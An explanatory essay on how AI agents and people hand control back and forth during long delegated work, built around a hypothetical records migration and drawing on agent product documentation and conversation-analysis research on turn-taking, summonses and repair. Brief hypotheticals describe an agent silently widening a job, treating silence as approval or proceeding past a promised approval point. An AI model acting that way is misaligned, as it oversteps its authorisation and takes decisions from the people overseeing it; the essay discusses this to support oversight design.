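# How AI agents should signal and negotiate transfers of control with humans

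## What a transfer of control is

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code, editing files or sending messages. A person sets the task and may then watch closely, check in now and again, or leave. During the work, the decision about what to do next can pass from the agent to the person and back many times. Each change, in either direction and whoever starts it, is a transfer of control. People are practiced at something similar in conversation, where they settle many times a minute who speaks next and when someone else may come in.

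### A records migration

Suppose a company is moving 400,000 customer records to a new database. An engineer writes a page of instructions for an agent and goes into a long meeting. The afternoon might go like this.

| Time | What happens | What changes hands |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The engineer sends the instructions and leaves. | The agent takes over the task. |
| 14:20 | The agent finds 6,000 customers who appear twice, with different email addresses. The instructions do not cover this. | The agent asks. |
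| 14:45 | The agent reports that a test on 1,000 copied records worked, and carries on. | Nothing. |
| 15:05 | The agent is ready to write to the live database. | The agent seeks approval. |
| 15:30 | The old system demands a code that it has sent to the engineer's phone. | The agent hands back. |
| 16:10 | With 150,000 records copied, the engineer remembers that closed accounts must stay behind. | The engineer cuts in. |
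| 17:30 | The agent finishes the corrected copy, reports and stops. | The engineer has control again. |

A run is the work an agent does from a human message until it stops. A check-in is any point in a run where the agent addresses the person. A check-in does not have to transfer control, as the 14:45 message shows.

At 14:20 the agent lacks a fact about what the company wants, so it asks a clarification question, and the engineer takes over only the decision about which address to keep. At 15:05 the agent has worked out its next step but lacks permission, so it makes a confirmation request. At 15:30 the agent has to hand over the step itself, because only the engineer has the phone and neither information nor permission would help. At 16:10 the engineer starts the transfer, and the agent cannot choose when it happens.

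These differences matter because a reply that settles one kind of check-in leaves the others open. OpenClaw is an agent that people can reach through chat apps such as Slack and Telegram, and *Ask user*, the manual for its question tool, separates the kinds of check-in. Agents should use the tool for decisions that belong to the user, not to ask whether they may proceed. A separate kind of request covers steps that only a person can do, such as signing in through a browser, and once the person reports the step done, the agent must check that it worked. No answer expands the agent's permissions. If the engineer replies "keep the newer address" at 14:20, the agent has a rule for duplicates but still has no permission to touch the live database.

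Consumer agents have made hand-backs like the one at 15:30 since at least 2025, when OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* described a browser agent that asked its user to take over for login and payment details. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) review 22 agent systems and use "control transfer" more narrowly, to mean what the person does to the agent. They separate interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the person also does some of the work. In both cases, they argue, much depends on whether the system aborts actions already in progress, finishes the current step or rolls back.

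### How an agent works

An agent consists of a language model and a program around it, which engineers call the harness. The model only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the instructions and the conversation so far. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as running a command. The harness carries out the tool call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, and then, as Bolin puts it, "control returns to the user". The loop ends the same way whether that message is a report or a follow-up question, so the user can tell only from the wording whether the agent has finished or needs something.

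Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of an agent asked to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and then writes a closing message. This takes three rounds with tool calls and one without, while the migration might take hundreds. A developer can also cap the number of rounds or the money spent, so control may return to the person at a point unrelated to the state of the work.

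Sources use the word "turn" differently. Bolin uses it for the whole run, and Anthropic uses it for a single round of model output and tool results. In the study of conversation, a turn is one speaker's stretch of talk, and it is best to keep the word for that meaning.

A new message can reach the model only between actions, when the harness builds the next prompt. GitHub's *Steering and queueing messages in the Copilot SDK* describes how this works in a toolkit for building agents. A "steering" message enters the conversation just before the next model call, so if a tool call is under way, the message waits for it to finish. If the run ends first, the message starts a new run. How soon a person can reach an agent therefore depends partly on how the agent divides its work. Suppose the agent is copying the records with one long command that, at 16:10, has fifty minutes left. If the engineer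 sends a correction then, the model won't receive it until 17:00, after the closed accounts have moved too. If the agent had copied the records in batches of 5,000, a message could have reached it about once a minute.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives users ways to avoid the wait. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, pressing Escape cancels the running tool call at once, while typing a correction and pressing Enter lets the call finish first. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* describes a shortcut that can move a running command to the background, where it continues while the model reads the message. Each option would cause a problem in the migration. Escape would leave the copy half done, Enter would let the command finish copying the wrong records, and the background shortcut would let it keep copying closed accounts while the agent reads the instruction to leave them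 out.

Products also differ in when they deliver a queued message. In Claude Code, a message queued during a tool call reaches the model at the next boundary within the same run, and it stays grey on the screen until the agent starts on it. OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* says that a queued message waits for the next run, and that the person can press a different key to send a message sooner. GitHub holds the message until the run ends by default. Someone who knows one of these tools could easily misjudge when a correction will reach the agent in another.

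Clarification questions come from the model, whereas permission prompts come from the harness. To ask a question mid-run, the model calls a dedicated tool. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* describes one that presents multiple-choice questions, which the agent cannot use if a developer restricts its tools and leaves this one out. A permission prompt appears when the model requests an action and none of the harness's rules settles whether to allow it. The harness then pauses and asks the person, even if the model's output shows no sign of doubt. The person may allow the action, or refuse and give a reason. The application can also let the person edit the command before it runs, and the model then receives the result without being told about the edit. After a refusal, Anthropic notes, the agent typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue.

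In both kinds of pause, the person may be away when the agent needs an answer. Anthropic lets the pause last indefinitely. OpenClaw by default gives the person 15 minutes to answer an ordinary question, then the agent continues on its best judgement. Work that depends on an unfinished human-only step stays blocked. If the engineer is in a meeting when the agent asks its question at 14:20, the migration stops under Anthropic's design until the engineer answers. Under OpenClaw's, the agent picks its own rule for 6,000 pairs of addresses at 14:35.

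Permission prompts have recently become rarer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August an automated classifier that checks each tool call would replace routine prompts for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the person's environment. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness resumes prompting the person. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would seem to include writes to live customer records.

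An agent's memory of its instructions is also limited. A model has a context window, the maximum amount of text that one model call can take in and produce, and a long run can fill it. The harness then replaces older material with a summary, which developers call compaction. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the process. If the engineer's page said "never touch the archive tables", the agent that starts writing at 15:40 may be working from a summary without that line. Anthropic recommends keeping standing rules in a separate file, which the harness includes in every request.

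### What the study of conversation offers

Conversation analysis is the study of how people organise talk. The sociologist Harvey Sacks developed it with Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Analysts record natural interactions, such as phone calls, family dinners or medical consultations, and transcribe the pauses, overlaps and changes of pitch along with the words. They then collect many instances of a pattern and ask what the participants are doing with it. They do not accept invented dialogue as evidence, and they give little weight to people's later accounts of their own habits.

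The most important evidence is the next turn. If one person remarks that the room is cold and another closes the window, the second person has shown that they took the remark as a request, so the analyst need not guess anyone's intentions. Exceptions are useful for a similar reason. When a question gets no answer, the asker usually repeats it or wonders aloud what is wrong, which is evidence that people treat answering as an obligation.

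The field is relevant to agents because speakers face a similar problem. With no referee and very little time, they have to work out who goes next, when a newcomer may join, and whether they have understood each other. Its use of replies as evidence also suits agent logs. If the engineer answers a check-in with "why are you asking me this?", the reply shows how the check-in came across, whatever its designer intended. The method is less useful when no reply comes. In conversation, even a second of silence after a question is meaningful, but an hour of silence in a log may only mean that the engineer is in a meeting.

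The founding account of turn-taking covers ordinary, informal conversation. People take turns differently in courts, meetings and news interviews. Since the rules vary with the activity even among people, we shouldn't expect the rules of casual conversation to work unchanged for a person and an agent running a database migration.

In research on machines, mixed-initiative interaction is joint work in which either the person or the machine may take the lead at a given moment. Designers have to decide when the software should act without being asked, when it should offer or ask first, and when it should stay silent.

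Adjustable autonomy is the design of systems whose freedom to make decisions without a person can change during a task. A robot might steer itself across open ground and pass control to an operator at a narrow doorway. Claude Code's permission modes are a simple example, since the engineer can switch mid-session between approving each edit and letting the agent edit freely.

### Holding the floor and holding authority

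People in conversation take turns holding the floor, the recognised right to be the one speaking. Everyone is present, a turn occupies the others' attention for some seconds, and a speaker who loses the floor usually loses no more than the rest of a sentence. An agent in the middle of a run instead holds the authority to act, which is permission to change things in the world on somebody's behalf.

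An agent can easily have authority to act without having the floor, and vice versa. For example, an agent that copies records in silence has authority to act but is not using the floor. In Claude Code's plan mode, an agent may explain at length what it would do, but it has no permission to edit the source files. At 16:10 the engineer takes the floor by sending a message, but the agent keeps copying until something stops it.

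A speaker who is interrupted can start the sentence again, but an agent interrupted during a migration may leave a customer's address in one database and the latest order in the other. Claude Code saves a snapshot of each file before editing it so that the person can restore it, but Anthropic points out that these snapshots can't cover actions on remote systems such as databases. The person may also be away when the damage happens, since people now leave some agents to work alone for hours.

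The agent and the engineer also have unequal standing, whereas friends in conversation have roughly the same claim to the next turn. According to Bolin, every item in the Codex prompt carries a role that sets its weight. In descending order, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. The agent writes the assistant messages and the engineer writes the user messages, so the agent ranks below the engineer, who ranks below whoever built and configured the agent.

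Designers of agents therefore need to decide when an agent should yield and at what point in its work, when it should ask, and whether it may ever resist an interruption. An agent that stops over every odd record is over-asking, and the engineer returns from the meeting to find almost nothing done. Silently choosing among 6,000 pairs of addresses is under-asking. When the engineer wants the copying to stop at 16:10, the agent may have good grounds for predicting that stopping mid-batch would damage records. The way speakers hold the floor cannot alone settle whether the agent may finish the batch first or may only give a warning and stop, because that is a question about authority.

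## How speakers take, keep and release a long turn

In ordinary conversation, nobody has an automatic right to a long turn. Someone with a long story has to get the others to make room for it and let them know when it is over. An agent with an afternoon of work ahead is in a similar position with the engineer.

### One unit at a time

The standard account of how people settle who speaks next is *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974), which is still the most cited article in the linguistics journal *Language* (Fitzgerald, 2025). The three sociologists wanted to explain some easily observed facts. One person usually speaks at a time, and when two people talk at once, the overlap is brief. Most changes of speaker happen with little or no gap. Yet nobody decides beforehand who will speak in what order or for how long.

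In their model, speakers build turns out of units, which may be sentences, clauses, phrases or single words. While a unit is under way, listeners can predict roughly what it will take to complete it. A person who gets a turn has the right to one unit. The point where that unit could be complete is a transition-relevance place, where someone else may properly start. Three rules apply there, in this order:

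1. If the current speaker has selected someone, for example by asking them a question by name, that person has the right and the duty to speak next.
2. If the speaker has selected nobody, anyone else may start, and the first to start gets the turn.
3. If nobody else starts, the current speaker may go on but does not have to.

If the speaker goes on, the rules apply again at the next possible completion, and so on until somebody else takes over.

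The order prevents clashes, such as a speaker choosing Ben at the same moment that Lori chooses herself. It also keeps turns short in a group. A speaker who wants to choose the next person must do so before the first possible completion, and a listener who wants to speak must start at that point or risk losing the chance. With only two people, the pressure is weaker because a listener who lets one chance pass is sure to get another. An engineer working with a single agent can also let chances pass, but the longer the engineer waits to object, the more records there may be to correct.

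Under these rules, the meaning of a silence depends on what came before it. If someone has just asked a particular person a question, everyone hears the silence as that person's delay in answering. A silence after a remark that doesn't select a next speaker can become a lapse that nobody is obliged to end. In one transcript that Sacks and colleagues print, one person compliments another's sweater, the other murmurs a reply, and they then say nothing for ninety seconds, with no sign of trouble.

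An agent's message can call for an answer from the engineer, as "Which address should I keep?" does, or call for none, as "The test worked and I'm carrying on" does. Adding a short question to the second kind of message can make it call for an answer too. Speakers who have finished and find that nobody is taking over often add "don't you think?" or "you know?", which selects someone to speak next and lets them end their turn. An agent that closes a progress report with "Does that sound OK?" has likewise asked a question, perhaps without needing an answer. In the loop that Bolin describes, the run also ends there if the message contains no tool call. An agent that is going to continue should leave the question out.

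Questions also need an addressee when several people are present. In another recording, a speaker asks whether anyone in the group has read a certain story, and two people answer. When an agent posts a question to a channel of six engineers, any of them can answer, but all six may leave it to the others. Naming one engineer in the question makes that person responsible for replying.

### The speed of the changeover

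Anthropologists had reported large cultural differences in the timing of talk, so *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) compared ten languages, from those of traditional indigenous communities to major world languages. It measured the time between yes-or-no questions and their responses in video recordings of everyday conversation. In all ten languages, people avoided talking over each other and kept silences short. According to the summary in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, the gap averaged 208 milliseconds across the languages, from 7 in Japanese to 469 in Danish. People responded faster when their response confirmed what the question suggested, and also when the questioner was looking at them.

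Later work has widened the range. *Human turn-taking development*, a 2025 review, cites a study of 24 languages by Dingemanse and Liesenfeld that found an average of 59 milliseconds. At the other end, *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average of 750 milliseconds between question and answer in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, based on only 62 pairs of turns. About half of all silences in the recordings lasted longer than 0.9 seconds. The Garrwa researchers see their results as broadly consistent with those of Stivers and colleagues, but they used different methods and caution against direct comparison.

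These gaps are too short for people to wait for the end of a turn before thinking of a reply. According to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, finding and producing a single word takes upwards of 600 milliseconds, and a whole sentence takes well over a second. Listeners must therefore start preparing a reply while the other person is still talking, which they can do only because they have followed the turn and can predict its end.

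Millisecond timing matters little in a migration that lasts all afternoon, but people still need to predict what comes next. An engineer who comes out of a meeting to find a request for approval has not been following the work and cannot give a quick, informed answer. If the engineer has already read a numbered plan, "step 2 of 4 is done" is enough to show how far the agent has got and what comes next. Without a plan, a person has almost no way to predict where the run will end or when it will next reach a good point to step in.

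### Making room for a story

The third rule lets a speaker go beyond one unit, but only until someone else starts. This works poorly for a story, which makes little sense if someone changes the subject after the first sentence. Mandelbaum, in a handbook chapter on storytelling, describes a story as suspending the usual arrangement. The teller takes an extended turn, and the listeners pass up the places where they could start speaking.

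Speakers take, keep and release a long turn by agreement with their listeners. In *An Analysis of the Course of a Joke's Telling in Conversation*, Sacks divides a telling into three consecutive sequences: the preface, the telling and the response. Goodwin gives an example in *Notes on Story Structure and the Organization of Participation* (1984). Ann offers to tell a story, and a listener asks to hear it. Ann then tells it over twelve lines of transcript, and the others join her in talking about it afterward.

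The preface is itself a short turn, so the ordinary turn-taking rules apply to it. Someone who says "the most awful thing happened at work" has used one unit, and the others can reply "what?" or "you told me yesterday". This lets listeners refuse the story before it starts. The preface can also help them recognise the end, since they know to listen for something awful.

Speakers also announce actions other than stories in advance. In *Preliminaries to Preliminaries*, Schegloff examines openings such as "Can I ask you a favor?" and "I wanna tell you something". The speaker names the kind of action that is coming without yet performing it, so the listener learns that more will follow and roughly what it will involve.

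During a long telling, listeners say continuers such as "mm hm" at places where they could have taken a turn. A continuer shows that the listener is still there and leaving the turn with the teller. In *Sequencing in Conversational Openings* (1968), Schegloff observed that people with a lot to say may routinely leave slots for these sounds, so that each "uh huh" commits the listener to hearing a little more. However, a continuer is weak evidence of attention. Schegloff retells an old joke about a husband who reads the sports page and says "Yes, dear" whenever his wife pauses, even when she asks whether he is ignoring her. An engineer who clicks "continue" on each message from an agent may be paying just as little attention.

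### Summons and answer

All of this assumes that the other person is already listening. Schegloff studied how people get to that point, using about 500 telephone calls to and from the complaint desk of a police department in the American Midwest. In every call but one, the person who picked up the phone spoke first. In the exception, an officer called the Red Cross, someone lifted the receiver, and a second of silence followed. The officer then said "Hello", and the other person answered "American Red Cross".

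Schegloff explained this call and all the others by treating the ring as a summons, like calling someone's name or tapping them on the shoulder. A summons requires an answer, so when someone picked up but didn't speak, the officer summoned them again by saying hello. Once the other person has answered, the summoner must say something more and the answerer must listen. The summoner must also stop summoning, which is why someone on the way to the door complains about continued knocking. If no answer comes, the summoner may try again, though Schegloff's impression was that people rarely do so more than three to five times. They often change method between attempts, for example from ringing the doorbell to knocking.

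An agent's notification serves as a summons, and most of these obligations make sense for the agent. It should have something to say when the person responds. It should stop sending reminders once the person has replied, even if the reply is only "just a minute", which people use to show that they have heard but cannot attend yet. If nobody answers, a second attempt by another route, such as a text message after a chat message, is more promising than a tenth identical alert. The agent should wait longer than a telephone caller would, though, because an engineer in a meeting may need an hour to respond. Even on the telephone, callers sometimes gave up too soon, and the telephone company asked them to allow at least ten rings for people to reach the phone.

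Agents can also state their business in the summons. Schegloff compares two ways of calling a child in from play. A child who hears "Johnny, come home, it's time for dinner" can later claim not to have heard. If the mother calls "Johnny?" and the child answers "Yes?", the child can no longer claim that. The bare call gives better proof of attention, but it commits the person before they know what the matter is. At 14:20 in the migration, the engineer is better served by the whole question: "6,000 customers have two email addresses. Should I keep the newer one?" It takes a few seconds to read and lets them judge whether it can wait. At 15:30, the agent needs someone with a phone in hand before a login code expires, so it makes sense to check first: "I need you for two minutes to enter a login code. Are you at your phone?"

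When a summons goes unanswered, people first conclude that nobody is there or that the person is asleep. If they can see that the person is present and awake, they suspect a snub. Nothing in Schegloff's account allows the summoner to treat silence as agreement to whatever they were going to ask. Likewise, an agent that asks whether it may write to the live database and gets no answer has good reason to suppose that the engineer is away, but not that the engineer approves.

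Even an answer may settle less than it seems to. Picking up the phone shows that someone is present, but not that they are ready to talk, and neither does a read receipt on a chat message. In *Answering the Phone*, Schegloff adds that a neutral answer to a summons lets the summoner go ahead without showing what the answerer expects to follow. If the agent writes "I have a question about the live database" and the engineer replies "yes?", the agent may ask its question, but it doesn't yet have approval for anything.

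### The same steps in a run

None of these studies covered people handing hours of work to software, so the comparison with agents is only an analogy. It can still lead to usable messages. Suppose the engineer stays at the desk for a few minutes after sending the instructions at 14:00.

| Time | Counterpart in a story | What the agent might write |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Preface | "I'm going to move all 400,000 customer records, open and closed accounts alike. I'll (1) look for duplicates, (2) test on 1,000 copied records, (3) write to the live database in batches of 5,000 and (4) compare the two databases. I expect to finish at about 17:30. I'll stop for your approval before step 3. Shall I start on steps 1 and 2?" |
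| 14:45 | Slot for a continuer | "Steps 1 and 2 are done. The test found no errors. I'm preparing step 3 and will stop before I write anything to the live database." |
| 15:05 | A fresh preface | "I'm ready to write to the live database and have stopped. The copy will take about 80 minutes, and I can pause after any batch. May I start?" |
| 16:00 | Slot for a continuer | "I've copied 100,000 of 400,000 records without errors and am carrying on. I can stop cleanly after any batch, about once a minute." |
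| 17:30 | Recognisable ending | "The migration is finished and nothing is still running. All open accounts are in the new database. I removed the closed accounts that I had copied before your 16:10 message." |

The plan at 14:02 is a bid for a long turn. Like a story preface, it is short and comes when the listener can refuse without losing anything. The words "open and closed accounts alike" might also have reminded the engineer of the closed accounts two hours earlier, making the correction at 16:10 unnecessary. If the plan had been only "I'll migrate the customer records", the engineer would have had nothing to correct.

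The engineer's "go ahead" grants the agent a long turn, much as a listener's "what happened?" grants one to a storyteller. But the listener gives up only a few minutes and isn't responsible for the story, while the engineer is authorizing changes to customer data on the company's behalf. The agent's plan therefore has to be more specific than a story's preface, and the approval covers only the steps named in the plan. A storyteller can move on to another story without asking again, but an agent that decides halfway through that the archive tables need moving too has to make a new request.

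If the engineer's instructions already authorise the duplicate check and the test, the agent can end its plan with "I'm starting on steps 1 and 2 now" instead of a question. No one then needs to reply, so the work can proceed even if the engineer has already left. At 15:05 the agent lacks permission, so it must ask and wait.

Progress reports fit the comparison less neatly, because the agent sends them, whereas continuers come from the listener. A report is more like the opening a storyteller leaves for an "uh huh", and the engineer will usually not respond. Under the third rule, a speaker may continue when nobody else starts. An agent may reasonably continue after an unanswered report too, if it stays within the steps the engineer approved. Silence is not further approval, since the engineer may not have seen the report.

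A useful report also has to come at an opening. In conversation, a listener can come in wherever a sentence could be complete. In an agent's run, an opening has to fall between tool calls, because only then can a correction reach the model, and at a point where stopping does no damage. The end of a batch meets both conditions. A report sent halfway through an 80-minute command that the agent cannot safely stop would invite the engineer to step in when doing so would cause harm. The 16:00 message is helpful mainly because it tells the engineer when stopping is safe, and less because it gives the figure of 100,000 records.

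The closing report releases control, so the engineer must be able to recognise it as the end. In a conversation, listeners show that they have recognised the end of a story by starting to talk about the story. Only the wording of an agent's last message distinguishes a report from a question, so the message should open by making clear which it is, as in "The migration is finished" or "I have stopped and need a decision". It also helps to say that nothing is still running, since a background command can keep changing records after the message is sent.

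### Settled on the spot or agreed in advance

Sacks and colleagues place the ways of sharing out turns on a scale. Ordinary conversation is at one end, because people settle each turn as it comes. Debates are near the other end, because the rules fix the order of speakers and which side each turn must argue. In meetings, which fall in between, the chair has the right to speak first and after anyone else speaks, and uses those turns to decide who goes next.

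When turns are settled on the spot, anyone can take the next one, but there is no guarantee that everyone will get a turn. Fixing turns in advance can provide that guarantee, but it keeps people from speaking until their turn comes. The three sociologists also noticed that turns grow longer as more of the order is fixed in advance. A speaker in a debate can talk for ten minutes because the other side knows its own ten minutes will follow.

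Long delegated work is more like a meeting than a chat. Some transfers of control are too important to depend on someone noticing an opening, so the parties can agree on them beforehand, as with the engineer's turn before the first write to the live database. Others can't be planned, because nobody knew about the 6,000 duplicates at 14:00. These transfers need something closer to conversation, where the agent can raise a matter when it comes up and the engineer can interrupt at any time. If the pattern from debates holds for agents, firm agreement on a few checkpoints should also make the engineer more willing to leave the agent alone between them. That seems plausible, but the observation about turn length comes from talk rather than delegated work.

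A meeting is an imperfect comparison because it has a chair, who listens to every contribution and decides what happens next. The engineer is in another meeting, so between checkpoints only the harness can act as chair, by applying rules that someone wrote earlier. These rules can stop the agent at the live database, but they will not catch unforeseen oddities that an attentive chair would notice, so the agent has to raise those itself.

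A system of rank can settle who decides without silencing those who know something useful. Sacks and colleagues quote the anthropologist Ethel Albert on public discussion in Burundi, where rank strictly determined the order of speakers. Servants and other people of low standing were to stay silent until someone spoke to them. Yet Albert also found that juniors got to give their views in due course, and that a junior who first used the proper words of respect could then contradict a senior. In the migration, the agent ranks below everyone else, but it should be free to report the duplicates without being asked, even though it has no right to decide what happens to them.

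### Whether a machine can follow these rules

Designers began to build such findings into computer systems in the late 1980s, and some sociologists objected. Graham Button set out the objection in a 1990 chapter, *Going up a blind alley*, and two replies in the journal *Computational Linguistics* criticize his argument. Chapman's *Computer Rules, Conversational Rules* (1992) restates it as four contrasts. The rules in a program are written out explicitly. They directly cause what the computer does and it cannot break them, so they have the force of mathematical laws. But people mostly have no explicit version of the rules of conversation in mind. Those rules do not cause anyone to speak, still apply when someone breaks them, and have the force of social norms.

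Chapman illustrates the difference with the rule that people shake hands when someone introduces them. Anyone can refuse, but the rule still applies to those who do, because the other person may think them rude and expect an explanation. In the same way, the rule that questions call for answers still applies to someone who ignores a question, which is why their silence looks like a snub.

People can also use a rule to change a situation. Hirst (1991), in *Does Conversation Analysis Have a Role in Computational Linguistics?*, repeats an example from the sociologist John Heritage. Suppose people greet only their acquaintances, and a man greets a new colleague he has never met. He is probably using the greeting to treat the colleague as an acquaintance, rather than making a mistake. Button concluded that a computer running such rules as instructions could produce only an imitation of conversation.

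Hirst reviews an adviser on British welfare benefits, built by David Frohlich and Paul Luff, that took its turn-taking rules from conversation analysis. After each unit of the system's output, a button labelled "LET ME SPEAK" became available for a short time so that users could come in at a transition-relevance place. The rules also barred certain pairs of utterances, including a user's question followed by a statement from the same user. Hirst points out that people do this all the time, as when someone asks about disability benefits and adds that they broke an arm at work. The system had turned a pattern that people usually follow into a restriction on what they could do. Frohlich and Luff had not yet tried it on real users when they described it, so nobody knew whether it helped.

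Hirst nevertheless thought Button's objection failed, because a program can store the conversational rules as information and use higher-level rules to decide when to follow them, when to break them and how to interpret someone else's breach. Button had also argued that nobody could list in advance all the situations in which a rule applies. Hirst answered that courts face the same difficulty with laws and deal with it by reasoning from earlier cases, which programs had begun to do too. Chapman did not accept the first reply, arguing that the higher-level rules are themselves explicit instructions the program cannot break, so the difference Button described remains at the higher level.

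Chapman's own reply starts from computer networks. On an Ethernet, a common type of local network, only one machine may transmit at a time. No machine contains that rule as an instruction, and none could carry it out alone, because none can tell when another is about to start. Messages regularly collide, and the machines then detect the collision and resend them. The rule describes how the machines interact, and it still applies when they break it. Machines can therefore take part in a pattern that nobody programmed into them as a rule, so three of Button's contrasts fail. An Ethernet controller that causes a collision has not been rude, however, so the fourth contrast remains. Chapman considered social norms the hard part. He suggested that a system might come under them if it could explain its actions, help find the source of a misunderstanding and negotiate how to fix it.

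Both sides were arguing about programs whose designers wrote the rules one at a time. A language model learns its conversational habits from training on large amounts of text, so no programmer has to write "answer after a question". That considerably weakens the first of Button's contrasts. But the harness around the model still uses explicit rules. For example, a rule that blocks writes to the live database until the engineer approves takes effect whatever text the model produces.

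Button's doubts about the word "conversation" have lasted longer. With three co-authors, he extended the critique to much of cognitive science in *Computers, Minds and Conduct* (1995). Reeves (2019), in *Conversation considered harmful?*, still found it very unclear what designers mean when they call an interface conversational. An engineer with a migration to finish can leave that question open and need only know that people bring their expectations with them, so they take a plan as a commitment and an unexplained silence as a sign of a fault.

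The missing norm matters in practice when the agent writes "I'll stop for your approval before step 3", because the engineer will hold it to that as they would a colleague. A colleague who went ahead anyway would have to face the engineer afterward and might permanently lose their trust. The agent can apologize and explain, but it has no standing among colleagues to protect, and the customer records will already have changed. For the few steps where that matters, the engineer should have the harness enforce the stop as well.

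## How misunderstandings are noticed and put right

An agent can do everything it committed to in its plan and still do the wrong job. In the migration, the engineer forgot to say that closed accounts must not be moved, the agent took "the customer records" to mean all of them, and nobody noticed for two hours. Similar mismatches come up constantly in conversation, but most last only a few seconds because people have regular ways of catching them.

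### Who points out the trouble and who fixes it

*The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) gives the standard account of repair, the practices people use to deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Repair includes more than correction, since speakers often repair things that aren't wrong. One man in the paper's recordings says "the bell r-", stops, and says "the doorbell rang". People also let many real mistakes pass without repair.

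Either the speaker or someone else can start a repair, and either can complete it. All four combinations occur in the recordings.

| Who starts it | Who fixes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker | The speaker | Someone says "this year" and changes it to "I mean this quarter". |
| Another person | The speaker | Dan says that Al is here today. Roger asks "He is?" and Dan replies "Well he was." |
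| The speaker | Another person | Someone can't think of Mr. Watts's first name, and a listener supplies it. |
| Another person | Another person | Someone says that a group was "playing around", and the listener changes this to "fooling around". |

Speakers and listeners get chances to start a repair in a fixed order. The speaker can start one during the turn or in the brief moment after it, then the listener can in the next turn, and the speaker can again in the turn after that. Nearly all the repairs that Schegloff and colleagues found began within these three turns. Later research, reviewed in the primer *Repair*, found that listeners sometimes start one later.

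Listeners usually hold back to give speakers a chance to correct themselves. In one recording, a boy playing tag counts "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten". A girl lets him get to ten before asking "Eleven?", though she could obviously have corrected him. He repeats the mistake, another girl asks "Eleven?", and he changes it to seven. Similarly, when Ken calls a waitress a waiter in a teenage therapy group, Al only says "Wait-er?" and Ken supplies the right word himself.

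Schegloff and colleagues call this pattern a preference for self-correction, meaning a feature of how talk is organised rather than a feeling anyone has. Speakers get the earliest chances to correct themselves and mostly take them, while listeners mostly use their own chance to prompt the speaker to make the correction. Listeners who do offer a correction often soften it, as in "Y'mean narrow?". The researchers suggest this is because someone who understands a remark well enough to correct it also understands it well enough to reply, so a confident correction tends to sound like disagreement. They noticed one apparent exception in how parents talk to children, and thought it might extend to anyone still learning.

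Suppose the engineer's page says to copy 40,000 records, but the database holds 400,000. If the agent guesses that a zero is missing and silently adopts the larger number, it makes its own job ten times bigger. The engineer, not the agent, has the authority to set the size of the job, so the agent should point out the mismatch and let the engineer fix it: "The instructions say 40,000 records, but there are 400,000. Do you mean all of them?" If the page merely misspells a column name and only one column could match, the agent can carry on and use the right name in its next report.

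When the agent has made the mistake, it has the first chance to correct it and should do so before the engineer has to find it. People often phrase corrections as questions. If the engineer asks "Are you sure it's 6,000?", the agent should count again before it answers. If the second count is also 6,000, it should say so. Speakers in the recordings sometimes answer such a question by confirming what they said.

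### When a reply gives the misunderstanding away

Listeners can't start a repair if they don't know that they have misunderstood. But their replies give the first speaker the same evidence that analysts use to work out how listeners understood the previous turn. *Repair after Next Turn* (Schegloff, 1992) explains how speakers use these replies to catch misunderstandings without having to ask.

One of Schegloff's examples comes from a Civil Defense headquarters, where a press officer asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. The engineer says "Most of 'em" and starts pointing them out. She tells him that she means the roads, not the shelters. He says "Oh!" and begins again with the roads. Schegloff calls her correction a third-position repair because it comes third, after the misunderstood question and the reply that reveals the misunderstanding.

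These corrections often open with "no", then reject the mistaken reading ("I don't mean the shelters") and give the right one, usually after "I mean". The speaker may contrast the two readings, rephrase the original, give specific examples of what it covered, or explain why they said it. Schegloff describes this position as the last systematic opportunity in conversation to catch a misunderstanding. If the first speaker misses it, the two may go on talking with different things in mind.

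The first speaker's ability to catch a misunderstanding depends on how much the reply reveals. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) reprints part of a medical consultation in which a doctor asks whether the patient has ever had palpitations. The patient says no, and adds that their feet don't hurt but sometimes swell. The doctor realises that the patient doesn't know the word and explains that it means a racing heart. The patient says no again. If the patient had stopped after the first "no", the doctor would have had the same answer and no reason to doubt it.

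When an engineer asks an agent to migrate "the customer records", meaning only open accounts, the reply "Understood, I'll migrate the customer records" doesn't reveal whether the agent plans to include closed accounts too. The misunderstanding becomes visible in the 14:02 plan, which includes the words "open and closed accounts alike". The engineer can then correct it by replying, "No, I mean open accounts only", which is known as a third-position repair.

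In conversation, a mistaken reply usually comes almost at once and is only words, but an agent's mistaken action may come hours later and change customer data. The agent therefore needs to say how it understands the task before it acts, rather than rely on its first action to show this.

Repair may also work less well in writing. According to *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), an experiment by Corti and Gillespie found that people started repair less often when they communicated through a text interface, and even less often when they knew that an artificial agent had produced the words. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that Reddit users often start repairs that nobody completes. An engineer may therefore read a puzzling message from an agent and not ask about it, so the lack of a question is poor evidence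 that the message was clear.

### Three ways of asking

When listeners do start a repair, they have to choose how to ask. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, studied this choice in 12 languages from 8 language families, including English, Mandarin, the Ghanaian language Siwu and Argentine Sign Language. They went through 48.5 hours of video of families and friends talking and found 2,053 cases in which a listener started a repair. That is about one every 1.4 minutes. Three formats, alone or in combination, appeared in every language:

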